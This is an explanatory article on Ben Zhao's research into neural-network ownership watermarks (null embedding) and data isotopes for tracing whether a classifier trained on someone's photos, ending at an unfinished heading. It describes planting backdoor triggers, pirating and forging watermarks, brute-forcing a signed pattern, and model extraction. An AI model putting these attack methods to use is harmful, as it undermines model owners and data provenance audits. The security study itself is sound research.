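# Ben Zhao's research on watermarking neural networks and tracing training data

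## Which question each method answers

Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, leads a research group that has worked on two kinds of proof about neural networks, the programs that learn from examples to recognise or produce images, text and other data. One kind shows which company trained a network, and the other shows that a company trained a network on a particular person's images. People easily confuse them because both involve hiding a signal in a network and looking for it later, but they serve different people in different disputes. Zhao is better known for Glaze and Nightshade, two programs that artists use to spoil a network's training, not to prove anything about it.

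Zhao and Heather Zheng lead the SAND Lab (Security, Algorithms, Networking and Data), which works on security, machine learning, networked systems and data mining, according to the University of Chicago. Since 2016, Zhao has worked mostly on security and privacy in machine learning and mobile systems, according to the university's *Ben Zhao* page. He is also a technical expert in several class actions over AI, including *Bartz v. Anthropic*, according to LightBox Expo's speaker biography, *Ben Y. Zhao*.

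Huiying Li, Emily Wenger, Zhao and Zheng posted the ownership paper, *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, in October 2019 and last revised it in December 2020. It seems never to have gone beyond a preprint. The method is meant to protect a company that has spent heavily on a model, wants to license it to customers, and needs a way to show that a copy in someone else's hands is its own. It does not detect whether a model was trained on someone's data.

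In *Data Isotopes for Data Provenance in DNNs*, Wenger, Li and colleagues (2022) took the side of the person whose photos a company has collected. Li is Xiuyu Li of UC Berkeley, and the other authors are Zhao and Vitaly Shmatikov of Cornell Tech. The final version (Wenger and colleagues, 2024) appeared in the first 2024 issue of the *Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies*. Wenger and colleagues describe detecting the use of personal data as complementary to earlier work that tried to make such data unusable. Glaze and Nightshade also try to make data unusable, and a university podcast page, *Fighting Back Against AI Piracy with Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng*, calls them a kind of "poison pill".

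### Taylor and the face classifier

Wenger and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented user, Taylor, who posts selfies and worries that a facial recognition company has collected them. Suppose the company gathers photos of 1,000 people and labels each photo with the person's identity, so all of Taylor's selfies share one label. Training runs the photos through the network many times and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability it gives each photo's correct label. The result is a classifier, which can only choose among those 1,000 labels. For any new photo, it returns 1,000 probabilities that add up to 1. A clear picture of Taylor might get 0.93 for Taylor's label, 0.02 for a lookalike's, and close to 0 for each of the others.

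Taylor never sees the parameters or the photo collection. At best, Taylor has query access, meaning the company runs a service where anyone can submit a photo and see the probabilities the model returns. Wenger and colleagues also assume that Taylor doesn't know who else's photos the company has, can't choose the label, and can't predict when posting what model someone will train. They assume that the company won't help and that Taylor has no special hardware or expertise.

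A customer who licenses the classifier may train it further, perhaps on photos of its own staff. This is called fine-tuning. It changes the model's parameters and may erase a signal hidden in the model.

Whoever controls the training can also plant a trigger. Suppose the company adds a small yellow square to a few hundred photos of assorted people, labels them all "Taylor", and trains as usual. The finished classifier works normally on ordinary photos but labels any photo with the yellow square "Taylor". This planted response is called a backdoor. An attacker can use a backdoor for sabotage, but an owner can use one as a watermark by keeping the pattern secret and later showing a judge that a disputed copy responds to it. However, anyone holding a copy can fine-tune a second trigger into it and show that to the judge too. *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* aims to defeat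 this piracy attack with null embedding, a way of training the model so that one secret pattern never changes its answer.

Taylor could use a verified watermark to identify whom to complain to, but not to find out whose photos the company used. Taylor also can't plant a trigger, which requires control of the labels, because Taylor controls only the pixels. Taylor can instead use isotopes, which are photos with a faint mark blended in and have a weaker effect than a trigger. A classifier trained on enough of them will give Taylor's label a somewhat higher probability whenever the mark appears, say 0.1 instead of 0.01, usually without changing its top answer.

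### Why membership inference is weak evidence

Photos have to be marked in advance, and most people whose photos are already online did not do this. Membership inference needs no preparation, because it relies on a model's outputs tending to be more confident on the examples used to train it. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati, Shmatikov and colleagues (2016) trained a second model to distinguish a classifier's predictions on its training examples from its predictions on other inputs. They tested classifiers built with commercial services from Google and Amazon, including one for a task based on hospital discharge records, and found that such models can reveal who is in their training data.

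A simpler version uses only the loss, which measures how far an output is from the right answer. The loss is often the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the right label. If the classifier gives Taylor's label a probability of 0.99 on a selfie, the loss is about 0.01, and at 0.60 it is about 0.51. The tester picks a threshold and declares that any photo with a lower loss was in the training set.

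In a dispute, it matters how often such declarations are wrong. A selfie may have a loss of 0.01 because the company trained on it, or because it is a sharp, well-lit picture of a face that the classifier learned from other photos. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that the attacks frequently flag examples that closely resemble a training example but were not in the training set. They imagined an auditor presenting such an attack to a judge and jury, and the accused company discrediting it by showing how it performs on those similar examples. They concluded that the attacks can identify a memorised group of similar examples but can't reliably show which of them the company used. That might be enough for Taylor, who objects to facial recognition in general, but not for a photographer suing over one picture.

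Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, made the objection general. Suppose the company has collected a dataset that includes Taylor's selfie, and flips a coin to decide whether to delete the selfie before training. The test's false positive rate is the chance that it accuses the company when the company did delete the selfie:

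$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D_0)}[\,T(f,x) \in S\,]$$

Here $x$ is the selfie, $D_0$ is the dataset without it, $f$ is a model trained on $D_0$, $T$ is the test score, and $S$ is the range of scores that the tester treats as proof. The probability is over models. Estimating it would require training the classifier on $D_0$ many times and counting the false alarms. Researchers can do this with small models and public data. Taylor can't, because the company keeps its data and training procedure private, and retraining the largest models would be too expensive anyway. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) treats these limits as realistic for an auditor and notes that they rule out the strongest attacks, which depend on training other models for comparison.

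The usual workaround is to run the test on material that the company can't have used, such as photos taken after the training ended, and report how much of it the test flags. Zhang and colleagues give a toy case in which this estimate is badly wrong. Suppose that models trained without $x$ still have a loss of 0 on it half the time, by chance in training, and a loss of 1 otherwise. Every other unused item has a loss of 1. A test that flags any item with a loss below 0.5 then wrongly flags $x$ half the time, but its error rate on the other items is zero.

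Newer material also differs from older material in ways unrelated to training. Zhang and colleagues give the example of news articles, where later ones mention later events. Selfies also change as phones improve and faces age. Comparing a published work with versions that its author held back avoids the problem of dates, but a model can still learn about the published version from what other people write about it online. If J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter", a model trained on Wikipedia and none of the novels would still have a lower loss on the Potter text than on the Osborne text.

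In *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) come closest to a reply. They accept that rigorous proof about a single item is out of reach for large models, and instead aim for a list of suspected items in which the expected share of wrong entries stays below a chosen level. In their example of how high that share can get, 1,000 of a million candidate items were in the training set, and a test with a false positive rate of 0.1% catches 80% of them. The test produces 800 correct accusations and about 999 wrong ones, so 55.5% of the list is wrong.

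Their method compares each candidate's score with the scores of items known to be unused, then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for testing many hypotheses at once, to decide which candidates to list as used. On the language model Pythia-1.4B, with a target error rate of 5%, an average of 4.94% of the listed items were in fact unused, against 13.11% for an earlier method. The guarantee holds only if the known unused items come from the same distribution as the unused items among the candidates. Liu and colleagues could arrange that by randomly splitting a dataset in which they already knew which items were used. Nobody in a lawsuit can do the same, and their suggestion of using material from after the training cutoff is open to Zhang and colleagues' objection. The method may help someone who is auditing a large archive and has comparable unused material, but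 it does little for someone trying to trace one selfie.

In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) also conclude that membership inference is insufficient on its own. They point out that the 2025 ruling on training in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case Zhao has worked on, relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions. The court considered no technical analysis of the model's behavior.

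### What a sound test needs

Zhang and colleagues do consider some tests sound, including one that uses a random draw instead of retraining. Adapted to Taylor's case, the test would have Taylor prepare 100 different marks, draw one at random, blend it into the selfies and post them. The other 99 would stay private and unused. Later, Taylor would add each of the 100 marks in turn to photos of other people, send them all to the classifier, and rank the marks by how much each raises the probability of Taylor's label. The evidence is the published mark's position in that ranking.

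If the company never used the marked selfies, the classifier has no connection to the lottery. Whatever order it puts the marks in, only one can come first, and the chance that Taylor drew that one is 1 in 100. More generally, if there are $K$ marks and Taylor accepts any of the top $k$ places as proof, then

$$\text{FPR} \leq \frac{k}{K}$$

Accepting only first place out of 100 marks gives a false-positive rate of at most 1%. Accepting the top five gives at most 5%, and getting down to 0.1% takes at least 1,000 marks. The test requires no retraining, and the marks don't have to behave alike. One might resemble Taylor's glasses and raise the probability of Taylor's label in any classifier, but Taylor has only a 1 in 100 chance of drawing it.

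The bound depends on the mark being drawn uniformly at random, so a mark that Taylor chose for its looks would not qualify. Publishing the mark must also not change the rest of the training data. If Taylor's friends copied the mark onto their own pictures of Taylor, a classifier could learn it without training on any of Taylor's uploads. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend marks that carry no information, such as a random string in the hidden code of a web page, where hardly anyone but a data crawler will read it.

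An owner could also cheat by testing all 100 marks first and only then announcing which one had been "published", and would win every time. Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026) prevent this in a working system for text, described in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*. A trusted body issues $K$ marks made of invisible characters. An author draws one, and the system records a cryptographic commitment to it, a code that prevents anyone from swapping the mark later. The author then hides the mark throughout a set of documents. To audit a model, the author prompts it with the first part of the mark, counts how often the model returns the second part, and repeats this with the $K-1$ reserved marks.

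In experiments with fine-tuned language models, the system detected 96.7% of true cases with no false positives. But Li and colleagues assume that the company is not trying to remove the marks, and a company that expects a lawsuit might well try to.

The 1% is the chance of a false alarm in one test of a model that wasn't trained on the tester's photos. If 1,000 people each test a classifier that used none of their photos, about ten should see their own mark rank first. The bound covers only false alarms. A mark too faint to leave a trace could rank anywhere even if the company used every photo, so a failed test doesn't rule out that the company used them.

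Zhang and colleagues also accept statistical watermarks in text and verbatim extraction, which means getting a model to reproduce a long passage of the disputed work. A face classifier returns only probabilities, so it can't reproduce a passage or a photo, and Taylor can only use marks. Wenger and colleagues designed their isotope test before Zhang and colleagues published this argument. The test compares the user's mark with an outside mark and uses neither the lottery nor the reserved list.

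| Method | Who uses it | What they do beforehand | Access to the model | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model watermark | The company that trained the model | Trains a secret response into the model | Queries | Who trained the model |
| Membership inference | Anyone with a suspect item | Nothing | Queries; the strongest versions also require training other models | A hint that the item, or one like it, was in the training data |
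| Data isotopes | A person posting images | Blends a mark into some of them | Queries, ideally returning probabilities | The model associates the mark with that person's label, which points to training on the marked images |
| Random secret mark | The owner of images or text | Draws one of $K$ marks, commits to it and publishes only that one | Queries | Training on the marked work, with a false positive rate of at most $k/K$ |
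| Glaze and Nightshade | Artists | Alter their images before posting | None | Nothing; the aim is to interfere with training |

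## Proving who trained a model

Huiying Li and colleagues tried piracy attacks on two earlier watermark designs before proposing null embedding in *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*. Both designs were easy to pirate.

Both designs date from 2018. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, trained a classifier to give preset wrong labels to a secret set of abstract images. Jialong Zhang and colleagues at IBM used triggers, such as a word printed on a photo. To play the attacker, Huiying Li and colleagues took a watermarked classifier and 5,000 of its training images. They fine-tuned it to respond to a new set of abstract images, or to the word "HELLO" where the owner had used "TEXT". This took 10 epochs (passes through the training images), or just one for a face classifier. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, the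 attack had these effects:

| Watermark | Accuracy on ordinary photos | Owner's watermark | Pirate watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract images | 84.7% before, 84.0% after | 100% before, 98.2% after | 98% |
| Printed word | 86.0% before, 85.6% after | 100% before, 100% after | 100% |

A judge would see two working watermarks and could not tell which came first. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the pirate's set worked 93% of the time, while the success rate of the owner's abstract images fell to 48.8%.

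Adi and colleagues had anticipated this attack and argued that further fine-tuning would expose the pirate, because it would damage the newer watermark much more than the original. Huiying Li and colleagues repeated their setup and found the opposite. After 10 epochs of fine-tuning, the pirate's watermark still worked 82% of the time on average across three tasks, compared with 57% for the owner's.

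The first model watermark had a similar weakness. In *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017) hid a string of bits in a network's parameters. They averaged the parameters of one layer, multiplied the averages by a secret matrix, and trained the network so that the signs of the results encoded the string. Reading the string requires a copy of the parameters, not just query access. Wang and Kerschbaum showed in 2019 that an attacker can write a new string into such a model and largely erase the old one.

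All three designs rely on a trained network's ability to keep learning. The owner trains it to do something unrelated to its main task, and a pirate can then train it to do something else in the same way. Neither addition disrupts the network's recognition of digits or faces.

### How null embedding works

Huiying Li and colleagues wanted the classifier's ordinary accuracy to depend on the watermark. In their design, the owner uses a private key to sign a short string containing its identity and a timestamp. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Hash functions, which turn any input into a scrambled but repeatable number, then convert the signature into a square of black and white pixels, a position for the square, and one of the classifier's labels. The owner doesn't choose any of these directly.

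Stamping the pattern $p$ on an image $x$ replaces the pixels under its white cells with 2,000 and those under its black cells with −2,000. Ordinary pixel values in these experiments run from 0 to 1. Null embedding trains the classifier $F$ to give the stamped image the same, correct label $y$ as the original:

$$F(x \oplus [p, \lambda]) = F(x) = y$$

Here $\oplus$ denotes stamping and $\lambda$ is the extreme value, 2,000. The idea is that a network trained from the beginning to ignore one such pattern builds its ordinary recognition around ignoring it, and that a different pattern would require an incompatible arrangement. Experiments support this, but there is no proof.

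A judge who only checked that the pattern had no effect would sometimes find a watermark that nobody had embedded. The team saw a few of these false positives and suspected that some regions of an image barely affect the classification anyway. They added a "true embedding", a trigger made from the same pattern with black and white swapped. Any image stamped with the swapped pattern must get the label that the hash picked. In the face classifier from the previous section, a selfie of Taylor with the original pattern would still be classified as Taylor, but anyone's selfie with the swapped pattern would be classified as, say, person 412. The team calls the combination dual embedding.

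The owner trains the network from scratch to minimise the sum of three losses:

$$\ell(x, y) + \alpha\,\ell(x \oplus [\mathrm{inv}(p), \lambda],\, y_W) + \beta\,\ell(x \oplus [p, \lambda],\, y)$$

The first term is the usual penalty for mislabelling an ordinary image. The second penalises the network when an image with the swapped pattern, $\mathrm{inv}(p)$, doesn't get the hashed label $y_W$. The third applies when adding the original pattern changes the network's classification. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the two watermark terms.

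To claim a model, the owner gives a trusted authority the string, the signature and the public key. The authority checks the signature, recomputes the pattern and label from it, and stamps a set of test images with the original pattern and with a swapped version. The claim succeeds if more than 80% of the images keep their correct label under the original pattern and more than 80% switch to the recomputed label under the swapped one. The first figure can't exceed the classifier's ordinary accuracy, so a classifier that is right 75% of the time would fail. The watermarked CIFAR-10 models passed with an average of 84.1%, which leaves little room for later loss of accuracy.

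On MNIST, the pattern is a 6×6 block in a 28×28 image. Its 36 cells allow $2^{36}$ patterns, or about 69 billion. Combining these with $22 \times 22 = 484$ positions and 10 labels gives about 333 trillion possible watermarks, so two owners are very unlikely to get the same one by accident.

Deliberate copying is easier than the team suggested. A pirate who knew the owner's pattern could sign string after string until one produced the same block, position and label. The team considered copying unrealistic because SHA-256, the hash function they used, is practically impossible to reverse, but this attack doesn't require reversing it. On MNIST it would take about 333 trillion attempts, which is a lot of work but feasible for a well-equipped attacker. On a task with motion-sensor readings, where each input is only 80 by 3 values, the team used a 3×3 block. That leaves fewer than 250,000 possible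 watermarks, and a laptop could sign that many strings in minutes. Bigger images would solve the problem because they have room for bigger blocks.

### Results of the piracy attacks

Huiying Li and colleagues tested the design on four image tasks, spoken digits and motion-sensor readings. For each task they trained 10 watermarked models and tried to add 50 random pirate watermarks to each, using the amount of training that had defeated the earlier designs. The table gives averages over the 500 attacks on each task.

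| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Owner's watermark after | Pirate watermark after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.4% | 21.2% | 2.8% | 11.9% |
| Faces | 97.8% | 19.0% | 1.6% | 5.2% |
| Traffic signs | 96.1% | 11.2% | 6.8% | 7.0% |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 85.6% | 24.4% | 6.8% | 13.5% |
| Spoken digits | 97.9% | 34.5% | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Motion-sensor readings | 87.7% | 35.5% | 12.2% | 25.2% |

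The typical pirate ended up with a broken classifier and no valid watermark. Training for 100 epochs instead of 10 helped only a little. On MNIST, much smaller training steps kept the classifier's accuracy above 90%, but the pirate watermark's accuracy stayed below 20% and the owner's watermark survived.

Results varied widely around these averages. On spoken digits, the pirate watermark's average of 27.8% had a standard deviation of 38.9 points, so some attacks must have worked much better than others. The team didn't report how many of the 500, if any, passed the 80% threshold, or how well the classifier still worked in those cases.

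A pirate who has all the training data can eventually force their own watermark into the owner's model. On MNIST, this took about ten times as many batches of images as the roughly 100,000 needed to train a new model with the same watermark, because the network had to unlearn its old rules first. With 1% of the data, even a million batches recovered only about half of the accuracy. A pirate with enough data would do better to train a new model, and there would then be no dispute over who trained it.

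Watermarking reduced accuracy only slightly, by 0.6 percentage points on average and by at most 2 points, on CIFAR-10. The team also tested models without a watermark against 1,000 random watermarks per task, and none passed. Zero out of 1,000 is still compatible with a false positive rate of about 0.3%. That rate is low enough for a single honest claim, but an accuser could sign thousands of strings and bring to court only the one that happened to pass.

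In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed that a dishonest accuser can alter images so that most classifiers trained for the same task give them a chosen wrong label. The accuser registers these images as a watermark and later claims to have found it in a competitor's model. This worked against every scheme they tested, and against the model behind Amazon's Rekognition service. They listed null embedding as vulnerable without testing it. Their argument looks weaker for that scheme, because the authority computes the pattern from a signature and chooses the test images itself, so the accuser has no images to tamper with.

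### Using the watermark in a dispute

The extreme pixel values create a practical problem that *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* doesn't discuss. An ordinary image file usually stores brightness on a scale from 0 to 255, so it can't hold a pixel value of 2,000. An owner who can only upload photos to a rival's service therefore couldn't run the test. The owner would need a service that accepts raw numbers, or a court order for a copy of the model.

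If a customer has adapted the model to a new task, the authority needs the model's parameters and the owner's training data in addition to queries. The team turned a German traffic-sign classifier into one for US signs, which removed the label that the true embedding depends on. They then restored the network's old labels and trained it for three epochs on the German data, after which the watermark passed verification at 93% to 96%.

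Anyone who learns the pattern can also corrupt the watermark with a small amount of training. The authority therefore has to keep the pattern secret, or the owner has to embed several watermarks and reveal only one in each dispute. The owner must decide how many to embed before training, because null embedding prevents anyone, including the owner, from adding watermarks later. A company that has already trained a model would have to retrain it from scratch to protect it. The largest models are the most expensive to retrain, and the team had too little computing power to test the method even on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photos.

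Nobody seems to have tested null embedding independently. *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (2020) credits it with preventing a second watermark but includes no experiments. The review also notes that most work in the field had used small research datasets like MNIST. In *SoK* (2021), Lukas, Jiang and colleagues tested eleven other watermarks, including those of Uchida, Adi and the IBM team, and found that attackers could remove every one.

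Whether a judge needs piracy resistance at all is also debatable. Liu, Zhang and colleagues propose that owners publish a timestamped cryptographic commitment to the model and its watermark. If a model has two watermarks, the one with the earlier timestamp wins. Huiying Li and colleagues had objected to a similar rule because a pirate might register first, but a pirate needs the model to do that, so it can happen only if the owner releases the model before registering it.

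Yao, Song and Jin (2025), in *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, propose another way to settle an ownership dispute. The owner can give the judge a copy that contains only the original watermark, while every copy the pirate has contains both. This fails if the pirate's training erases the original watermark, as it largely did with the abstract images on MNIST. Their design, NeuralMark, is meant to prevent such erasure. It hides bits in the parameters, as Uchida and colleagues did, but uses the watermark to choose which parameters carry them. In their example with 16 parameters, the owner and the pirate have different four-bit watermarks. After one round of selection, each has eight parameters, four of them shared. After a second round, each has four and they share none. Training the model to carry the pirate's bits is then less likely to disturb the owner's. Yao and colleagues tested NeuralMark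 on five image tasks and one text task. Checking the watermark requires access to the model's parameters.

If an owner registers every model before releasing it, a timestamp is simpler than null embedding and doesn't restrict training. Null embedding is more useful if the owner didn't register the model.

### Copies trained on a model's answers

In model extraction, a thief sends the model many images, records its answers, and trains a new network on the images and answers. A null embedding doesn't carry over to the new network, so the thief can avoid the watermark this way.

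Huiying Li and colleagues replied only that extraction, or training a copy on a model's answers, takes a lot of data or time. Their traffic-sign classifier was right 96.1% of the time. They used it to label 100,000 photos from ImageNet, about two and a half times the size of its original training set, and a copy trained on those labels was right 94.0% of the time. They also considered an attacker who starts with 5,000 images and generates more to use as queries. Reaching 95% accuracy that way took about 9.5 times as long as training from scratch on labelled data.

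The comparison with training from scratch is not very reassuring, because a thief usually steals a model for lack of labelled data. The 94% copy is a bigger worry because it was made without a collection of traffic signs. The team said they were looking into "entangled" watermarks, which other researchers had designed so that copying a model's ordinary behaviour would also copy the watermark.

### Ownership of language models

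Null embedding suits classifiers whose inputs are grids of numbers. A language model's input is a sequence of words or word fragments from a fixed list, and nothing on that list is equivalent to a pixel value of 2,000. In 2020 the team was still exploring how to extend the method to text.

For language models, much of the later work uses fingerprinting, in which the owner adds nothing during training and instead looks for responses distinctive to its model. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes several versions. LLMmap sends a model carefully chosen questions and uses machine learning to identify its exact version from the answers. PhyloLM treats models' text like genes to reconstruct their family tree. Unlike null embedding, such methods can be applied to a model already in circulation.

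It is hard to tell a copy of a model from one that merely resembles it. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) calls verifying that a deployed model derives from a protected one "a critical unsolved challenge". A language model can phrase the same answer in countless ways, which makes answers hard to compare, so the paper's method restricts the model to a fixed set of answers. Unrelated models have often learned the same public facts and would choose the same answers. To avoid this, the method builds its questions using a score computed only from the protected model. TRAP, an earlier method, uses optimised strings of text to identify one exact model. It misses copies that have been fine-tuned or compressed, and a customer who licenses a model is quite likely to do both.

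## Testing whether a classifier was trained on your images

To use data isotopes, Taylor only has to edit photos before posting them and query the classifier later. Earlier methods for tracing training data usually also required control over the labels, access to the company's dataset or parameters, or a model trained for comparison.

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020), in *Radioactive data*, traced the use of a whole image dataset by imperceptibly changing its images so that any classifier trained on them would carry a statistical trace. When 1% of the training images had these changes, they detected the trace with a p-value below 0.0001, meaning that a classifier trained without the changed images would show a trace that strong less than once in 10,000 times.

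One person is unlikely to have contributed 1% of a training set. FaceScrub, which Wenger and colleagues used in some of their experiments, has over 100,000 photos of 530 people. That is about 190 photos per person, while 1% of the collection is about 1,000. Radioactive data also requires a network that processes images much as the suspect classifier does, and reading the trace directly requires the classifier's parameters. Bouaziz, Usunier and El Mhamdi (2025) point out in *Data Taggants* that a tester with only query access has to train an imitation of the classifier on its outputs, which takes many queries.

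Another proposal was for users to plant backdoors in their own images, but this can require changing the labels, which Taylor doesn't control. Some backdoor attacks work without changing the labels, but the attacker needs a substitute model to work out which pixels to change. A third method shifted the colours of a user's photos. All users had to share only ten possible shifts, and a third party needed a lot of computing power to do the checking.

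### How the isotope test works

Classifiers often learn spurious correlations, links between a label and something irrelevant that happens to accompany it. If the training photos of wolves mostly show snow, a classifier may treat snow as evidence of a wolf. It can learn such a link from only a few examples, because memorising a rare detail lowers the loss and nothing in training shows whether that detail will matter later.

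Wenger and colleagues create such a link on purpose. Taylor's selfies all share a label, so Taylor only has to add a visual feature that serves the same purpose as snow to some of them.

Taylor first chooses a mark that seldom appears in ordinary photos and that nobody else is likely to use, such as a random picture of a teapot from ImageNet. Taylor then blends the teapot into some of the selfies, pixel by pixel:

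$$\text{new pixel} = v \times \text{mark pixel} + (1 - v) \times \text{photo pixel}$$

Here $v$ is the mark's visibility, from 0 to 1. At a visibility of 0.4, a photo pixel of 200 and a mark pixel of 50 give $0.4 \times 50 + 0.6 \times 200 = 140$. The marked photo looks like a selfie with a faint teapot over it. Taylor posts the marked selfies along with ordinary ones. For someone with as many photos as the average person in FaceScrub, marking 10% means marking about 19.

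Later, Taylor finds a classifier that may have been trained on the photos, and submits a few selfies to find out which label it gives them. Taylor then collects photos of other people and makes two copies of each, blending the teapot into one and a picture that Taylor has never published, such as a bicycle, into the other. Taylor submits both copies and compares the probabilities that the classifier gives to Taylor's label. Because the photos show other people, Taylor's face can't be the reason for a high probability. The bicycle serves as a control, since blending any picture into a photo can change the classifier's output.

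A paired t-test then checks whether the teapot copies score higher on average. If $\bar{d}$ is the average difference within a pair, $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences, and $n$ is the number of pairs, then

$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

A large $t$ gives a small p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference this large if the two marks had the same average effect. A round counts as positive if the p-value is below a threshold, which Wenger and colleagues usually set at 0.1. They ran five rounds of 250 pairs each, or 2,500 queries in all. If at least three rounds are positive, the user concludes that the company trained on the marked photos.

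A positive result doesn't identify which photos the company used, because the classifier learns the same link from all the marked selfies. Taylor could use a different mark on each website to find out where the company got the photos.

### Detection rates

Wenger and colleagues trained face classifiers on 65 people from the PubFig collection and marked photos of 20 of them. The table shows how often the test detected a mark, depending on how visible it was and what share of the person's photos carried it.

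| Visibility | 1% of photos | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 36% | 76% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 64% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When 10% of the photos are marked, the detection rate rises from 0% at a visibility of 0.3 to 100% at 0.4. At 0.2, the test detected nothing even when half the photos were marked. A mark at 0.4 can be plainly visible, so users have to post selfies that look odd. The team thought privacy-conscious users might accept this, since many people already post filtered photos.

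On FaceScrub, when only one person used marks, the marks needed a visibility of at least 0.4 and had to be on at least 15% of that person's photos, or about 28 photos. When many people each marked 10% of their photos, the test detected between 85% and 100% of them, even when half the people in the dataset took part. In the same experiment on PubFig, the test detected at least 98% at most settings but only 64% when a tenth of the people used marks, a drop the team didn't explain.

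The test also worked on larger models and on one whose training the researchers couldn't see. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it detected 96% of marks when up to 100 classes had marked images. The team also uploaded CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, to Google's Vertex AI service, which trained a classifier by methods it doesn't disclose. The test found the mark every time when one class was marked and 89% of the time when 20 were. This result is better evidence for Taylor's situation than the results on the team's own models, because Taylor won't know how the company trains its model either.

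Several people's photos may also end up under one label, as when a photographer's dog pictures are labeled "dog" along with everyone else's. The test detected at least 80% of marks when up to six users each marked 5% of the images under the same label. But it can't tell those users apart, because every mark raises the probability of the same label. The team didn't study labels with a great many contributors, where each person's share would be much smaller.

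Only ImageNet pictures blended into the training images worked consistently as marks. The team also tried a small square, scattered pixels and a picture of Hello Kitty. Each could raise the probability of its label, but often no more than a mark of the same type that hadn't been used in training. The ImageNet pictures contain more varied detail, which seems to make them easier for a classifier to learn.

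#### Sunglasses and bandanas

Some people can't edit the photos, for example when a surveillance camera takes them. Wenger and colleagues tested whether wearing an unusual object could serve as a mark instead. They added headshots of 10 people to FaceScrub, with one person wearing the object in 5 to 11 photos. The test detected sunglasses 90% of the time, dot stickers 50%, white tape 45% and a tattoo 25%. It never detected a bandana.

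To get these figures, the team had to loosen the threshold from 0.1 to 0.4. If the objects had identical effects, two rounds in five would still be positive by chance at 0.4. The comparison was also rougher because the sunglasses and the other objects appeared in different photos. The sunglasses result is promising, but it isn't strong enough to justify accusing a company.

### How often the test accuses an innocent company

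The digital marks have a similar problem, which the published false positive rates don't show. Wenger and colleagues measured false positives by swapping the two marks in the test. For a classifier trained on the teapot mark, a false positive meant that the unused bicycle mark raised the label's probability more than the teapot did. The rate was zero in most experiments, 2% on ImageNet and 7% on Vertex with 20 marked classes. The main exception to these low rates was a traffic-sign classifier, at 40%.

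In all these experiments, the classifier had learned one of the two marks, so it is unsurprising that the other usually lost. If Taylor accuses an innocent company, the company's classifier has learned neither mark. The swapped test therefore doesn't measure how often an innocent company would be wrongly implicated, which is the error that would matter most in a dispute.

Suppose the innocent company's classifier gives Taylor's label an average probability of 0.010 on photos with the teapot and 0.008 on photos with the bicycle, perhaps because the teapot's outline slightly resembles Taylor's hair. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.01, 250 pairs give $t = 0.002 / (0.01/\sqrt{250}) \approx 3.2$ and a p-value of about 0.001. That is far below the threshold of 0.1, so the test would give a false positive.

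In an appendix, Wenger and colleagues compared two unused marks using a CIFAR-100 classifier. As they had expected, the results were random even with ten rounds, meaning that true and false positive rates were roughly equal and the test couldn't tell one unused mark from the other. But the rates would be equal whether the test wrongly favoured each mark 1% or 40% of the time.

In *Anonymity Unveiled* (2024), Chen and Pattabiraman ran the isotope team's code on CIFAR-100. They first reproduced the published results, with 99.63% detection and no false positives in the swapped test. When they then compared pairs of marks that the classifier had never seen, the test returned a false positive in 37% of cases with the marks in one order and 34.6% in the other, an average of 35.8%. Chen and Pattabiraman were presenting a rival tool, so they had a reason to look for faults, but their check is fair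 and an accused company's lawyer would ask for it.

The five rounds don't prevent these errors. If each round had an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, three or more of the five would be positive less than 1% of the time. But every round compares the same teapot with the same bicycle, so a small difference between them tends to show up every time. Using more photos makes the problem worse, because the t-test can then detect smaller differences. The test checks whether two marks affect the classifier differently, and they can do so for reasons unrelated to Taylor's photos. Bouaziz and colleagues object on similar grounds to a group of t-test methods that includes isotopes. They argue that these methods rely on assumptions, without theoretical support, about how a model behaves when it wasn't trained on the marked data.

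A test that wrongly accuses 35.8% of innocent companies would make mostly false accusations if the large majority of the companies tested were innocent. Suppose 1,000 people each test a different company's classifier, and 100 of the companies used the tester's photos. The test would catch nearly all of the 100, but it would also accuse about 322 of the 900 innocent companies, so roughly three out of four accusations would be false.

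A stricter threshold helps. When Chen and Pattabiraman lowered it from 0.1 to 0.00000001, false positives fell to 1.9% and detection to 86.4%. In the example, that means about 86 correct accusations and 17 false ones. However, they measured the 1.9% on one dataset. It can't be calculated from the threshold, so Taylor can't know whether it holds for the company's classifier.

#### Repairing the test

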